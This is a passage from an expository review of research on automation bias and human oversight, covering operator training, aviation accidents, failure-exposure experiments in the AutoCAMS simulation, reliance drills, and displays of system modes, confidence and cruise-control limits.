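The lessons significantly improved accuracy on the traffic-light task, by 5.4 percentage points, in the statistical sense, and people also decided faster. The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the AI was so much better than people at those questions that there was less to learn about when to use it. The AI's explanations also sometimes showed that it was unsure, which warned people even without lessons.

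The traffic-light result is encouraging but not robust. Another group practised on examples from a different method, with feedback but no descriptions, and got 80.4% right. The difference between 80.4% and 82.6% could easily be chance, so it is unclear how much the descriptions contributed. When the people who had taken the full lessons also saw recommendations, they lost half of their advantage.

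A description also has to refer to something the operator can recognise before deciding. Everyone in the traffic-light experiment received a card with facts about the AI, including that it was right for 62% of images with one to four traffic lights and 86% of images with none. But a person who knows how many traffic lights there are doesn't need the AI. The card also gave the AI's accuracy for images with no cars (83%), which is easier to use because a person can look for cars first.

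Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, showed descriptions of the AI's behavior next to the cases they applied to, so people didn't have to remember them. Their 225 crowd workers identified fake hotel reviews, types of landscape in satellite images, or species of birds. For each task, one group worked alone, one with a simulated AI, and one with the AI and the descriptions. In each set of 30 cases, the AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases but on only three of ten from two kinds of case where it was weak. For those ten, a description gave the AI's accuracy on that kind of case or named the two classes it tended to confuse.

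People with the AI and the descriptions did better on the review and bird tasks than people working alone. They were not reliably better overall than people who had the AI without descriptions in any of the three tasks, though with only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The clearest gain came with two similar woodpeckers. People who had only the AI confused them more often than people working alone, and adding the descriptions removed that increase.

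The descriptions did not help people judge the reviews that the AI often got wrong. This is odd, because every review was either truthful or fake. If an AI is right about only 20% of a certain kind of review, doing the opposite of what it recommends is right 80% of the time. Either few workers thought of this or few were willing to do it. Cabrera and colleagues say the descriptions for the review task probably did not make clear enough what people should do. They recommend that descriptions be short, help people decide what to do instead of following the AI, and cover only common or serious failures.

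Cabrera and colleagues see descriptions of a system's weaknesses as a stopgap until developers can fix them. They argue that fixing one failure in a trained model can cause others, and that the necessary data may be expensive or hard to find. Developers could also rewrite the descriptions with each update so that operators learn what has changed.

These onboarding experiments all used crowd workers, so their results may not carry over to clinicians. A radiologist already knows which differences between scans matter and might generalise better from nine examples than a crowd worker. But radiologists also have established habits and see many more kinds of cases than a short course could cover. Mozannar and colleagues' 2021 paper cites a study by Cai and colleagues that collected what 21 pathologists wanted to know about an AI before using it. Those findings are useful for deciding what a course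 should contain, but the study did not test whether the course would improve diagnoses.

### What drivers learn about cruise control

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen speed and a set distance from the vehicle ahead. According to *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015), many drivers have only a rudimentary mental model of the system and trust it too much.

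Beggiato and Krems (2013) tested how the first description a driver receives affects their mental model of a system. They gave each of 51 drivers one of three descriptions. One listed all the system's possible failures, one was idealised and mentioned none, and one was wrong. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a summary of research on this question, reports that even incomplete and incorrect mental models became more realistic with experience. But the more drivers had to correct their mental model, the less they trusted and accepted the system. An idealised description raised trust at first, but trust then fell steadily as drivers met limits they had not expected.

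Experience can correct a driver's false belief only if the driver meets a situation that contradicts it. AutoVision News' *Practice Doesn't Equal Perfect* describes a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American road-safety charity, in which drivers learned to use a cruise control system. By the end, some wrongly believed that it worked in all weather, helped with steering, and reacted to stationary objects such as traffic cones. A driver who never uses cruise control near a traffic cone has no reason to doubt that last belief, and may only discover the mistake by having an accident.

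A system's name and the tone of its instructions can also affect what drivers expect. Autonomous Vehicle International reports an experiment in which 90 people learned about the same driving system under one of two invented names. Half heard it called "AutonoDrive" and received upbeat training about its capabilities. The others heard it called "DriveAssist" and received training that put more emphasis on its limits and the driver's responsibility. The AutonoDrive group came away more confident, and some were overconfident. Because the name and the training changed together, the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

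### Teaching limits or teaching responsibility

A modern car's automation may fail in heavy rain, in low sun, on sharp bends, at faded lane markings, and in many combinations of these, so a realistic description of its limits could be very long. In a doctoral thesis, DeGuzman (2023) argued that there may be too many limits for drivers to learn and remember. In her survey, knowing more about the limits had no significant effect on trust or intended reliance among drivers who had already used such systems.

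In *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, DeGuzman and Donmez (2022) compared two kinds of training for advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS). One taught the systems' limits, and the other stressed that the driver remains responsible for the car. They found no difference between the groups in knowledge of the systems or in how much people intended to rely on them. Both kinds lowered people's trust in the systems in situations where the systems might not work. Finding no difference doesn't prove that the two are equally good, and people may not drive as they intend to.

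In a later experiment, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), DeGuzman et al. measured driving in a simulator with driver assistance and a system that monitored drivers' attention. When nothing on the road hinted at an upcoming event, drivers with responsibility training took fewer long glances (three seconds or more) at another task than drivers with limitation training or no training. They also took over faster than drivers with limitation training.

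Drivers with no training also took over faster than those who had learned the limits. This may be because drivers who know a list of limits spend time working out whether the situation is on it, though the experiment did not test this. Specific content still had some value, since drivers with responsibility training spent more of their time looking at the cues before an event when the training had covered that event.

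These results are a reason to keep lists of limits short, but they don't justify replacing the list with a general reminder in every job. In Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, students who were warned to double-check the alerts still missed most of the dangerous medicines when the software failed. A general reminder may work better when an attentive person can see the problem without knowing the system's limits. For example, a driver who watches the road will see a stopped lorry even without knowing that cruise control tends to miss stopped vehicles. But a clinician who looks carefully at a scan from a new type of scanner may be unable to tell that the program is unreliable on such images.

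A short list of failures to teach would therefore concentrate on those that operators cannot recognise by paying attention, as well as those that are common or dangerous. Limits that are obvious when they occur could go into a manual. For driving, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025) noted that training can improve drivers' understanding but that researchers know little about which features of the training matter.

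### The 737 MAX and Asiana 214

Two sets of aviation accidents show the difference between a limit that nobody taught pilots and one that they had the chance to learn but did not understand. The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

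Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual or training. It had assumed that pilots would recognise its effects as a familiar fault in the tail trim and use the procedure they already knew. Indonesia's accident investigators listed the missing information among the factors contributing to the crash in their 2019 final report. The crew's experience of older 737s could not have taught them about MCAS either, because those aircraft did not have it.

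After the crash, Boeing reminded airlines of the procedure and told them about MCAS. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS again on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew switched off the electric trim, as the procedure required, but could not adjust the trim by hand. The aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Knowing that MCAS existed was not enough for the crew to save the aircraft, and pilots should never have had to correct the fault that triggered it.

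The crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214 had better access to the information they needed. On 6 July 2013, their Boeing 777 was too high on its approach to San Francisco. The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that started a climb, so he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In that mode, pulling the levers back put the automatic throttle on hold, so it stopped controlling the speed. The pilot expected the automatic throttle to keep the aircraft from flying too slowly, as it does in most other circumstances. The aircraft lost speed and struck a seawall short of the runway, and three passengers died.

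Boeing's manual mentioned the exception. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2014 that the pilot had misunderstood how the autopilot and automatic throttle worked together. It also blamed the complexity of the two systems and their inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training. The pilot had learned that the automatic throttle maintains the speed, which is nearly always true, and normal flights gave him little reason to question it. The Board recommended better training on the throttle's modes and when it does and does not activate by itself. A simulator session could include the exception, so that pilots see the speed fall while the throttle does nothing.

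## Does meeting automation failures in training make operators check more?

Trainers stage a failure, such as the one where the automatic throttle does nothing, to teach operators about that particular limit. Seeing the failure might also make operators check more in general, since people who have watched a system go wrong may be less willing to accept its next answer. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this in several experiments with a computer simulation called AutoCAMS.

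### The AutoCAMS task

AutoCAMS simulates the life-support system of a spacecraft. Five subsystems automatically keep oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within set ranges until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a false sensor reading. A decision aid called AFIRA then sounds an alarm, names the fault and lists what to do about it. The operator orders a repair, which takes 60 seconds, and in most versions controls the faulty subsystem by hand in the meantime. The operator also must record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears, so checking the aid takes time away from other work.

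AFIRA can miss a fault and sound no alarm, or it can sound the alarm and name the wrong fault. The operator can catch both mistakes by looking at the tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values, which do not depend on AFIRA. Each reading is hidden until the operator clicks on it, and it disappears again after ten seconds. The computer logs every click, so the researchers know which readings each person opened and when.

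The researchers use the clicks to measure two kinds of checking. Clicks made while everything seems normal show how far a person relies on the alarm to report faults. After an alarm, the researchers count how many readings relevant to AFIRA's diagnosis the person opens before ordering the repair. Two to four are enough to confirm most diagnoses.

This gives the researchers a fixed standard for a complete check, which most studies of complacency lack, but it doesn't establish whether a complete check is worth the time.

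### Training with missed alarms

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared students who had experienced missed alarms with students who had only been told these might happen. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one for not following the instructions. The students first learned to find and manage faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day, they learned to use AFIRA, and the experimenters warned them all that it could fail and told them to cross-check it.

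During an hour of practice with the aid, half the students saw it report all ten faults correctly. For the others, it missed two of the ten. To make sure these students knew about the misses, the experimenter had them write down every fault they noticed and gave them feedback every 20 minutes.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. AFIRA handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two, missed the 13th and gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th.

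| | Warned only | Warned and exposed to missed alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clicks per minute while all seemed normal | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The exposed students checked about a third more often during quiet periods, and far fewer of them overlooked the first fault that AFIRA missed. The warning alone evidently had little effect, as in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment.

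However, the groups were very small. The percentages for the first missed fault match 8 of 10 warned students and 2 of 11 exposed students, so each student accounts for 9 or 10 percentage points. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 points.

It is also unclear how the exposure helped. If it worked by making students check more, those who caught the first fault the automation missed should have been checking more than those who didn't, but Bahner and colleagues found no such difference. The sample may have been too small to reveal one. The exposed students may instead have learned what a fault looks like without an alarm, and so recognised it sooner from the same readings.

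By the second fault that the automation missed, the warned students had nearly caught up with the others. A single miss during the test seems to have taught them what the others had learned in practice. Exposure to failures in training therefore may not make operators more careful in the long run than experience on the job would. Its advantage is that operators can overlook their first such fault in a simulator, where it harms nobody.

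### Learning about one function at a time

The exposed students were no better at catching the wrong diagnosis. In both groups, students had opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting AFIRA's earlier diagnoses, and about three quarters followed the wrong one. Students who caught the mistake had already been checking more, opening 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it.

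Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) ran the complementary experiment, also with 24 participants, in which AFIRA's failures in training were wrong diagnoses. Participants who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that failures might occur. But Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey describe an earlier report of this kind of training, in which participants did not check more while the aid was silent.

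| Failures in training | Checking while the aid is silent | Checking of its diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms | More | No difference |
| Wrong diagnoses | No difference | More |

People seem to learn about the function that failed without changing their opinion of the rest of the system. In Lee and See's terms, their trust has high specificity, which is usually desirable. The students who had experienced missed alarms had also seen eight correct diagnoses in practice, so they had no particular reason to doubt the ninth.

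Such narrow learning is a problem when two functions depend on the same part. If an aid uses one sensor both to detect faults and to diagnose them, a bad sensor could cause it to miss one fault and misdiagnose another. An operator who responds to the miss only by watching more closely during quiet periods would still accept the wrong diagnosis. But in a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray, cited by Bahner and colleagues, distrust spread from one function to others.

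Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) compared both kinds of training in one experiment and tested participants a week later. The 45 participants trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process with an automatic system for repairing faults. For one group the system was fully reliable, for another it sometimes gave wrong diagnoses, and for the third it sometimes missed faults. In the test, all three groups encountered both kinds of failure.

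People who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when the system gave a wrong diagnosis, which fits the results from Berlin. They may have learned that the system sometimes misses faults but is right when it does give a diagnosis. The three kinds of training had also produced different levels of trust, but those differences disappeared during the three-hour test as people gained new experience with the system.

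Wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults did, whatever the training. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) found a similar difference in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. After several trials with an aid that worked perfectly, people unexpectedly got either wrong advice or none. Wrong advice reduced the accuracy of their diagnoses much more than missing advice did, because people can simply accept a wrong answer, but when there is no advice they can see that they have to work out the answer themselves.

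A course should therefore include at least one failure of every function that operators rely on. If there is time for only one kind of failure, these experiments suggest choosing wrong advice, because unprepared operators are less likely to catch it than a missed alarm. Missed alarms could take priority for a system where they do more damage.

### Trust recovers while checking stays high

In the second experiment of *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a larger sample of 88 engineering students to examine how good and bad experiences with an aid add up. This version of AFIRA carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed its diagnosis. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey add in *Misuse of automation*, a 2010 report of the same experiment, that students first had to pass a 45-minute test of finding faults without the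 aid. AFIRA was always right during their short practice with it, but the experimenters warned them to check every diagnosis.

There were four groups of 22 students. AFIRA gave two of the groups a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave every group either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. The experimenters told everyone to expect a longer session than most of them got, so that nobody could guess when it was about to end.

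Before each half-hour block, students rated their trust in AFIRA on a ten-point scale. In the group with 20 correct diagnoses and no early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, then dropped sharply after the wrong diagnosis to slightly below its starting level. In the group that saw a failure at the start, trust fell immediately and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. It never reached the other group's level, and the second failure lowered it less than the first had.

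Students who had met the early failure kept checking more than the others, even as their trust was recovering. They opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others, and this difference lasted for the whole session. Asking operators how much they trust a system could therefore give a manager a misleading picture of how carefully they check it.

The early failure also reduced commission errors. The table shows how many students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

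| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---:|---:|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, nine of the 44 students without an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had already seen a failure. The difference was statistically significant, but it was only seven students. The length of the run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. Manzey and colleagues had expected a longer run to make people less careful, because skipping a check without bad consequences encourages people to skip the next one. Twenty cases may be too few to have that effect, since operators at work may go for months without a failure.

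*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review that Manzey co-wrote, concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. Two students still followed the wrong diagnosis, which is consistent with that conclusion. But preventing every error is a high standard, and the early failure seems to have prevented most of them.

How long the benefit lasts is less clear. The early failure in this experiment came no more than about two hours before the test, in the same session. Sauer and colleagues' interval was a week, which is still short compared with the time between refresher courses. The experiments also don't show how often people make these errors at work. Across the AutoCAMS experiments, the share of students who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 12.5% to 74%, although the task was nearly the same. The simulation versions, amount of practice and faults differed,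 so comparisons between groups within an experiment are more informative than the error rates themselves.

### Looking without seeing

The early failure raised the average share of readings opened by only about five percentage points, but commission errors fell by more than three quarters. Perhaps the few readings that the other students skipped were the ones that mattered. The early failure may also have changed how closely students looked at the readings they opened, which a count of clicks doesn't measure.

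Manzey and colleagues had already seen signs of this in their first experiment, in which 42 engineering students used one of three versions of AFIRA and 14 worked without it. Eighteen of the 42 followed a wrong diagnosis, even though 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 who followed it had opened every reading they needed to see that AFIRA was wrong.

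The researchers then compared how long students had spent on each reading. When AFIRA was right, students who would later catch its mistake took about as long as those who would miss it. When it was wrong, the students who caught the mistake slowed down, presumably because they noticed that something did not fit, while the others kept their usual pace.

To find out what such students had taken in, the researchers stopped the second experiment as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. They asked what AFIRA had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened and how those readings related to one another. The 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had gone wrong in three ways:

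- Six had not opened all the readings they needed.
- Four had opened all of them but could not correctly report what they had seen.
- One knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

Manzey and colleagues call the second of these "looking-but-not-seeing". Three of the four students said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much too low. They would have seen normal flow if AFIRA's diagnosis had been correct. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings they had checked.

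The questions came after the decision, so the four students may have seen the low flow and then misremembered it to fit the answer they had accepted. The timings from the first experiment make inattention more likely, because students who noticed a contradiction would probably have paused over it. But four students is a small sample, and the students had repeated the same checks many times in a laboratory, where nothing was at stake.

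If this also happens at work, it would explain the earlier experiments that Lyell and colleagues mention, in which people looked at all the information and still followed bad advice. It would also limit what an employer can achieve by requiring checks. If a nurse must open the patient's allergy list before accepting a recommendation, the log will record a complete check whether or not the nurse reads the list. Asking the nurse to enter what the list says might work better, because someone who has not read it would have to look again. But none of these experiments tested that, and people can also learn to enter the expected answer without looking.

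Seeing a failure in training might help people pay attention to what they check. The second experiment cannot show whether it does, because only two of the students who had seen an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis.

### Failures that pilots expect

In the AutoCAMS experiments, failure training helped people with the kind of failure they had already met. Researchers have used airline pilots to test whether rehearsal also prepares people for a failure they don't expect.

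Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that all such pilots have to practise regularly: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots faced each emergency both as they knew it from training and in less predictable circumstances. They responded appropriately and much like one another to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied a great deal.

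Pilots who know which emergency is coming get no practice in recognising it, and the same could happen to operators training with an automated aid. If a trainer announces that the aid's next diagnosis will be wrong, trainees practise finding the right one but not noticing that they need to look for it.

Landman and colleagues (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, tested whether less predictable, more varied training helps pilots handle surprises. In a simulator, twenty pilots flew a type of aircraft largely unfamiliar to them and practised dealing with faults that made it hard to control. Ten practised the faults in a predictable way, while the other ten practised the same faults with less warning and in more varied circumstances. All twenty then had to apply what they had learned in a scenario with a surprise.

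The pilots with the varied training took longer to identify the faults during practice, but they understood the problem better and performed better in the surprise scenario. Practice speed was therefore a misleading measure of which training worked better. The two groups did about equally well on tests that did not depend on the training, so a difference in general flying ability is unlikely to explain the result.

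The result needs repeating because each group had ten pilots and the test came soon after practice. It also concerns aircraft faults, and neither experiment measured how carefully pilots check automated advice. Still, it suggests staging an aid's failures at unpredictable moments, in different functions, and among enough correct answers that trainees cannot guess which one is wrong. In an article on simulator training, van Paassen (2024) argues that operators will still need practice with automation and equipment failures when AI enters the workplace.

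### When exposure causes too much distrust

An aid has to fail much more often in training than at work, or trainees would finish the course without seeing a failure. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the aid missed one fault in five during practice. Operators who assumed it normally failed that often could spend too much time checking it, or stop using it.

Suppose an aid gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 cases and a full check takes one minute. An operator who checks every case spends almost 17 hours for each wrong answer found. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer could kill a patient, but not if the next person in the process would catch it anyway. Ignoring the aid altogether is usually worse than checking every answer. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students with AFIRA diagnosed nearly all the routine faults correctly, while students without it diagnosed about 91% correctly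 over the same period and took longer.

In the second experiment, students who had met an early failure trusted AFIRA less and checked slightly more of the readings, but they did not take significantly longer to decide whether to accept its diagnoses.

A different kind of training had a worse result. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether people learn to rely on an AI system appropriately if they first "debug" it by looking for flaws in its advice and explanations. The aim was to stop people from following bad advice without making them reject good advice. Among the 234 participants, the training reduced reliance on the AI but did not make that reliance more appropriate. The researchers suggested that seeing the system's weaknesses early may have discouraged people from relying on it.

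The results may differ because the AutoCAMS students could check any diagnosis against independent readings when they had doubts. People who have no good way to verify an answer can only ignore the advice or accept it despite their doubts. If this explanation is right, exposure to failures will help most where operators have another source of information and know how to use it. A radiologist, for example, may have an earlier scan to compare with the AI's answer, but a clinician who gets only a risk score may have nothing to check it against. No experiment has yet directly compared operators who can check the AI's answers with operators who can't.

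Trainers could also reduce the risk by telling operators how often the real system fails and that failures are far more common in the course than in normal work. Operators might still remember the failures better than the real failure rate.

An organisation can find out whether its operators have become too trusting by planting mistakes during normal work. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose drills that test whether people recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice, and argue that these drills should become a standard part of risk management. They discuss drills for healthcare professionals as an example but report no trial. Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command was much like such a drill, although it used paid testers.

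A drill should record how often operators reject correct advice as well as how many planted mistakes they miss. Otherwise, an operator who rejects everything would get a perfect score. In a hospital, someone would have to intercept each planted mistake before it reached a patient. The organisers could then tell the clinician at once that the mistake was planted, so that it does not lower the clinician's estimate of how often the real system is right.

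## What can a display show about a system's limits while it is in use?

After training, operators have to remember a system's weaknesses, perhaps months later and in the middle of other work. A display can remind them of a weakness when it matters. On an adaptive cruise control, it could show the mode, such as whether the system is following a car ahead or holding a set speed. It could show the system's confidence, such as the probability the software assigns to a radar echo being a car. It could also show how close the system is to a known limit, such as the hardest braking it can apply. A driver can't tell from the mode alone whether the car will brake hard enough.

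### Modes and hidden automation

The most common kind of display shows which mode the system is in, but operators can overlook it or fail to understand what the mode implies. On Asiana flight 214, the cockpit display changed to "HOLD" when the automatic throttle stopped controlling the speed. According to the US investigators, none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. A pilot who noticed would still have needed to know that the automatic throttle would not keep the aircraft from slowing down in this mode.

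Some automation has no display, and designers may intend this. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, point out that "transparency" has two opposite meanings. In computer networks, users don't notice a transparent system. Researchers who study operators usually use the word to mean that people can see what the automation is doing and why.

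MCAS, the system that pushed down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX, was transparent only in the first sense. Boeing considered a light to tell pilots that MCAS had failed, but later merged it into the failure indicator for the speed trim system.

Hiding automation can also be the right choice. Electronic stability control helps a car keep its grip when the driver brakes or steers, and Skraaning and colleagues see little reason to show drivers how it works. They warn that showing operators everything would almost certainly overload them. But operators need to see at least the automation they may have to overrule. Drivers don't have to correct stability control when it goes wrong, whereas Boeing relied on pilots to counter MCAS.

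### Transparency experiments

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested transparency in three experiments with licensed crews in nuclear control-room simulators. The first two concerned automation of individual parts of the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe several such devices, including interlocks, which block dangerous actions, and controllers, which regulate a temperature or pressure. An operator who tries to open a valve and sees nothing happen may not realise that an interlock has blocked it. Making these devices visible improved the crews' performance.

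In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures while separate displays showed what it was doing. The benefits seen in the first two experiments did not appear. This may be because the earlier displays revealed causes that operators could not otherwise see, while the later ones mainly gave them something else to watch.

Skraaning and colleagues mention a 2009 control-room experiment in which transparency overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks. The automation took the plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators had never worked with automation that controlled the whole plant. The researchers also varied the staffing, the overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of transparency.

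Military researchers have developed a three-level scheme called Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency. The first level shows the automation's planned action, the second adds the reasons for it, and the third adds the predicted outcome. An uncrewed vehicle might show its planned route, then the obstacle it is avoiding, then its expected arrival time.

When Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments on this scheme in 2020, they found that more transparency sometimes improved performance and trust. The effects on workload were mostly weak, and those on situation awareness were small or absent. Designers had also interpreted the levels differently, so the experiments do not show which information helped.

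*Calibrating reliance on automated advice* reports a clearer benefit. Participants managed simulated missions with uncrewed vehicles and accepted or rejected automated advice. With a more transparent display, they decided faster, found the work less demanding and trusted the automation more. They also used the advice more accurately, which suggests that the greater trust did not lead them to accept more wrong advice.

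Some participants also got a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully when their trust did not suit the situation. The message did not improve their accuracy. People seem to benefit more from information they can check the advice against than from a reminder to check it.

### Confidence displays in the cockpit

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can both cause a loss of control, but they need nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who follows a wrong diagnosis can make things worse. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested two displays designed to help with this problem. Each of 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that showed the recommended response.

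The status and command displays both helped pilots when the aid was right. When it was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than pilots without an aid. The harm was greatest with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. A status display leaves pilots to work out the response themselves, which may give them a chance to notice an inconsistency.

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) describes an experiment in helping pilots judge how far to rely on an icing aid at each moment. The aid used a neural network, a model that learns from examples. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others saw its current confidence and how that had changed over time. Those who saw its confidence had fewer stalls caused by icing and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

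Such a display could spare operators from learning to recognise the cases where an aid is weak. If the figure is accurate, they can take over whenever it falls below their own accuracy.

However, pilots may not want to weigh probabilities in an emergency. *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* describes early feedback on two prototypes for choosing where to divert a flight. Pilots wanted the system to be guaranteed trustworthy in advance and refused to judge how far to trust it during an emergency. They seemed to prefer unobtrusive hints about relevant information to a ranked list of airports. These are opinions about prototypes, and pilots might perform better with a display they say they don't want. Still, a confidence display will probably be more useful if pilots can follow it before the emergency starts.

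### When a confidence figure misleads

A confidence display helps only if the displayed confidence falls when the system is likely to be wrong, and a trained model's confidence may not. Many image classifiers divide a total probability of 100% among the categories they were trained on. A model trained only to distinguish "cancer" from "benign" may therefore give one of the two a high probability even when the image shows something else.

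A confidence figure can also be correct on average and still mislead. Suppose a program shows 95% confidence for each of 1,000 scans and is right about 950 of them. The hospital's old scanner produced 900 of the scans, and the program is right about 891 of those (99%). A new scanner produced the other 100, and the program is right about only 59. A radiologist who checks the program's overall record will find nothing wrong with the 95% figure, although it is far too high for scans from the new scanner. Separate records for each scanner would reveal the problem.

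Rare faults create another difficulty, even if the system performs exactly as its supplier promises. Suppose that one case in 1,000 has a fault, and that an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 5% of normal cases. In 100,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Alarm sounds | No alarm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fault (100 cases) | 99 | 1 |
| No fault (99,900 cases) | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms are real, or about 2%. An operator who has read that the alarm "detects 99% of faults" could easily believe that an alarm is 99% likely to be real. After a few weeks of false alarms, the same operator might start to ignore the alarms.

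Both reactions would be mistakes. An operator who investigates every alarm makes about 51 checks for each fault found, while one who checks every case makes 1,000. The alarm is useful if a check takes little effort compared with the harm a missed fault would do. A display that showed "about one in 50 of these alarms is a real fault" would be more useful than the detection rate to operators deciding whether to investigate.

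The same arithmetic can make a model's stated confidence wrong. Developers often train a model on a higher proportion of faults than occurs in practice, so that it has enough examples to learn from. If half of the training cases had faults and the model reports a 90% chance of a fault, the evidence is nine times as likely with a fault as without one. In a plant where only one case in 1,000 has a fault, the odds are then 9 to 999, so the true chance is about 0.9%. Developers can correct for this if they know how common faults are where operators will use the model, but a figure that is right at one site can be wrong at another where faults are more or less common.

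A second source of evidence helps a great deal. If two alarms with the performance in the table make errors independently, the chance of a real fault rises from 2% to 28% when both sound. Agreement between two sensors that ice over in the same cloud would be much weaker evidence, because their errors are not independent. Skraaning and colleagues suggest that MCAS might have worked safely in the background if it had required consistent readings from several sensors.

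### What users infer from a language model's wording

A language model's confidence is less obvious. The model assigns probabilities to possible answers as it writes, but users normally see only the finished text, so they have to judge from its wording how likely the answer is to be right.

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, measured how far people's judgement of a model's answers departs from the model's own probabilities. People recruited online read its answers to factual questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They overestimated the answers' accuracy and were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than they would have been with the model's probabilities. In Lee and See's terms, their trust was poorly calibrated and had poor resolution.

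Longer explanations made people more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. An operator who asks a language model to explain its advice may therefore trust wrong advice more. Both problems became smaller when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's probability, so that unlikely answers sounded unsure.

The models in that study are old, and newer ones may express doubt differently. But the effect of length depends on how people read, so a more accurate model would not necessarily remove it. Like any confidence display, wording matched to the model's probability will make a wrong answer more convincing if the model assigns that answer a high probability.

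### Making cruise control's limits visible

A limit that depends on something the system can measure is easier to display than confidence. A cruise control may be unable to detect that it has misread a radar echo, but its designers know how hard it can brake. Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, built a display based on that braking limit and tested it in a simulator with 24 drivers aged 25 to 40.

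The display shows one shape, which changes with three quantities:

- **Time headway** is the distance to the car ahead divided by the driver's own speed. As it gets shorter, the shape moves down.
- **Time to collision** is the distance divided by the difference between the two speeds. As it gets shorter, the shape grows taller.
- **Closing speed** is the difference between the two speeds. As it rises, the shape grows wider.

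Suppose a driver is travelling at 25 metres per second, 37.5 metres behind another car, which gives a headway of 1.5 seconds. If the car ahead suddenly slows to 20 metres per second, the headway is still 1.5 seconds at first, but the time to collision is now 7.5 seconds. The shape therefore grows before the gap has shrunk much. Dashed lines mark where the cruise control reaches its maximum braking, which is about a third of the car's full braking power.

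On one drive, the car ahead sometimes braked harder than the cruise control could. The group without the display took longer to brake as these failures became more severe, while the group with it braked faster and at a more consistent distance. There were five collisions without the display and none with it. The difference was statistically significant, but the test treats the collisions as independent, so the evidence is weaker if one driver had several of them.

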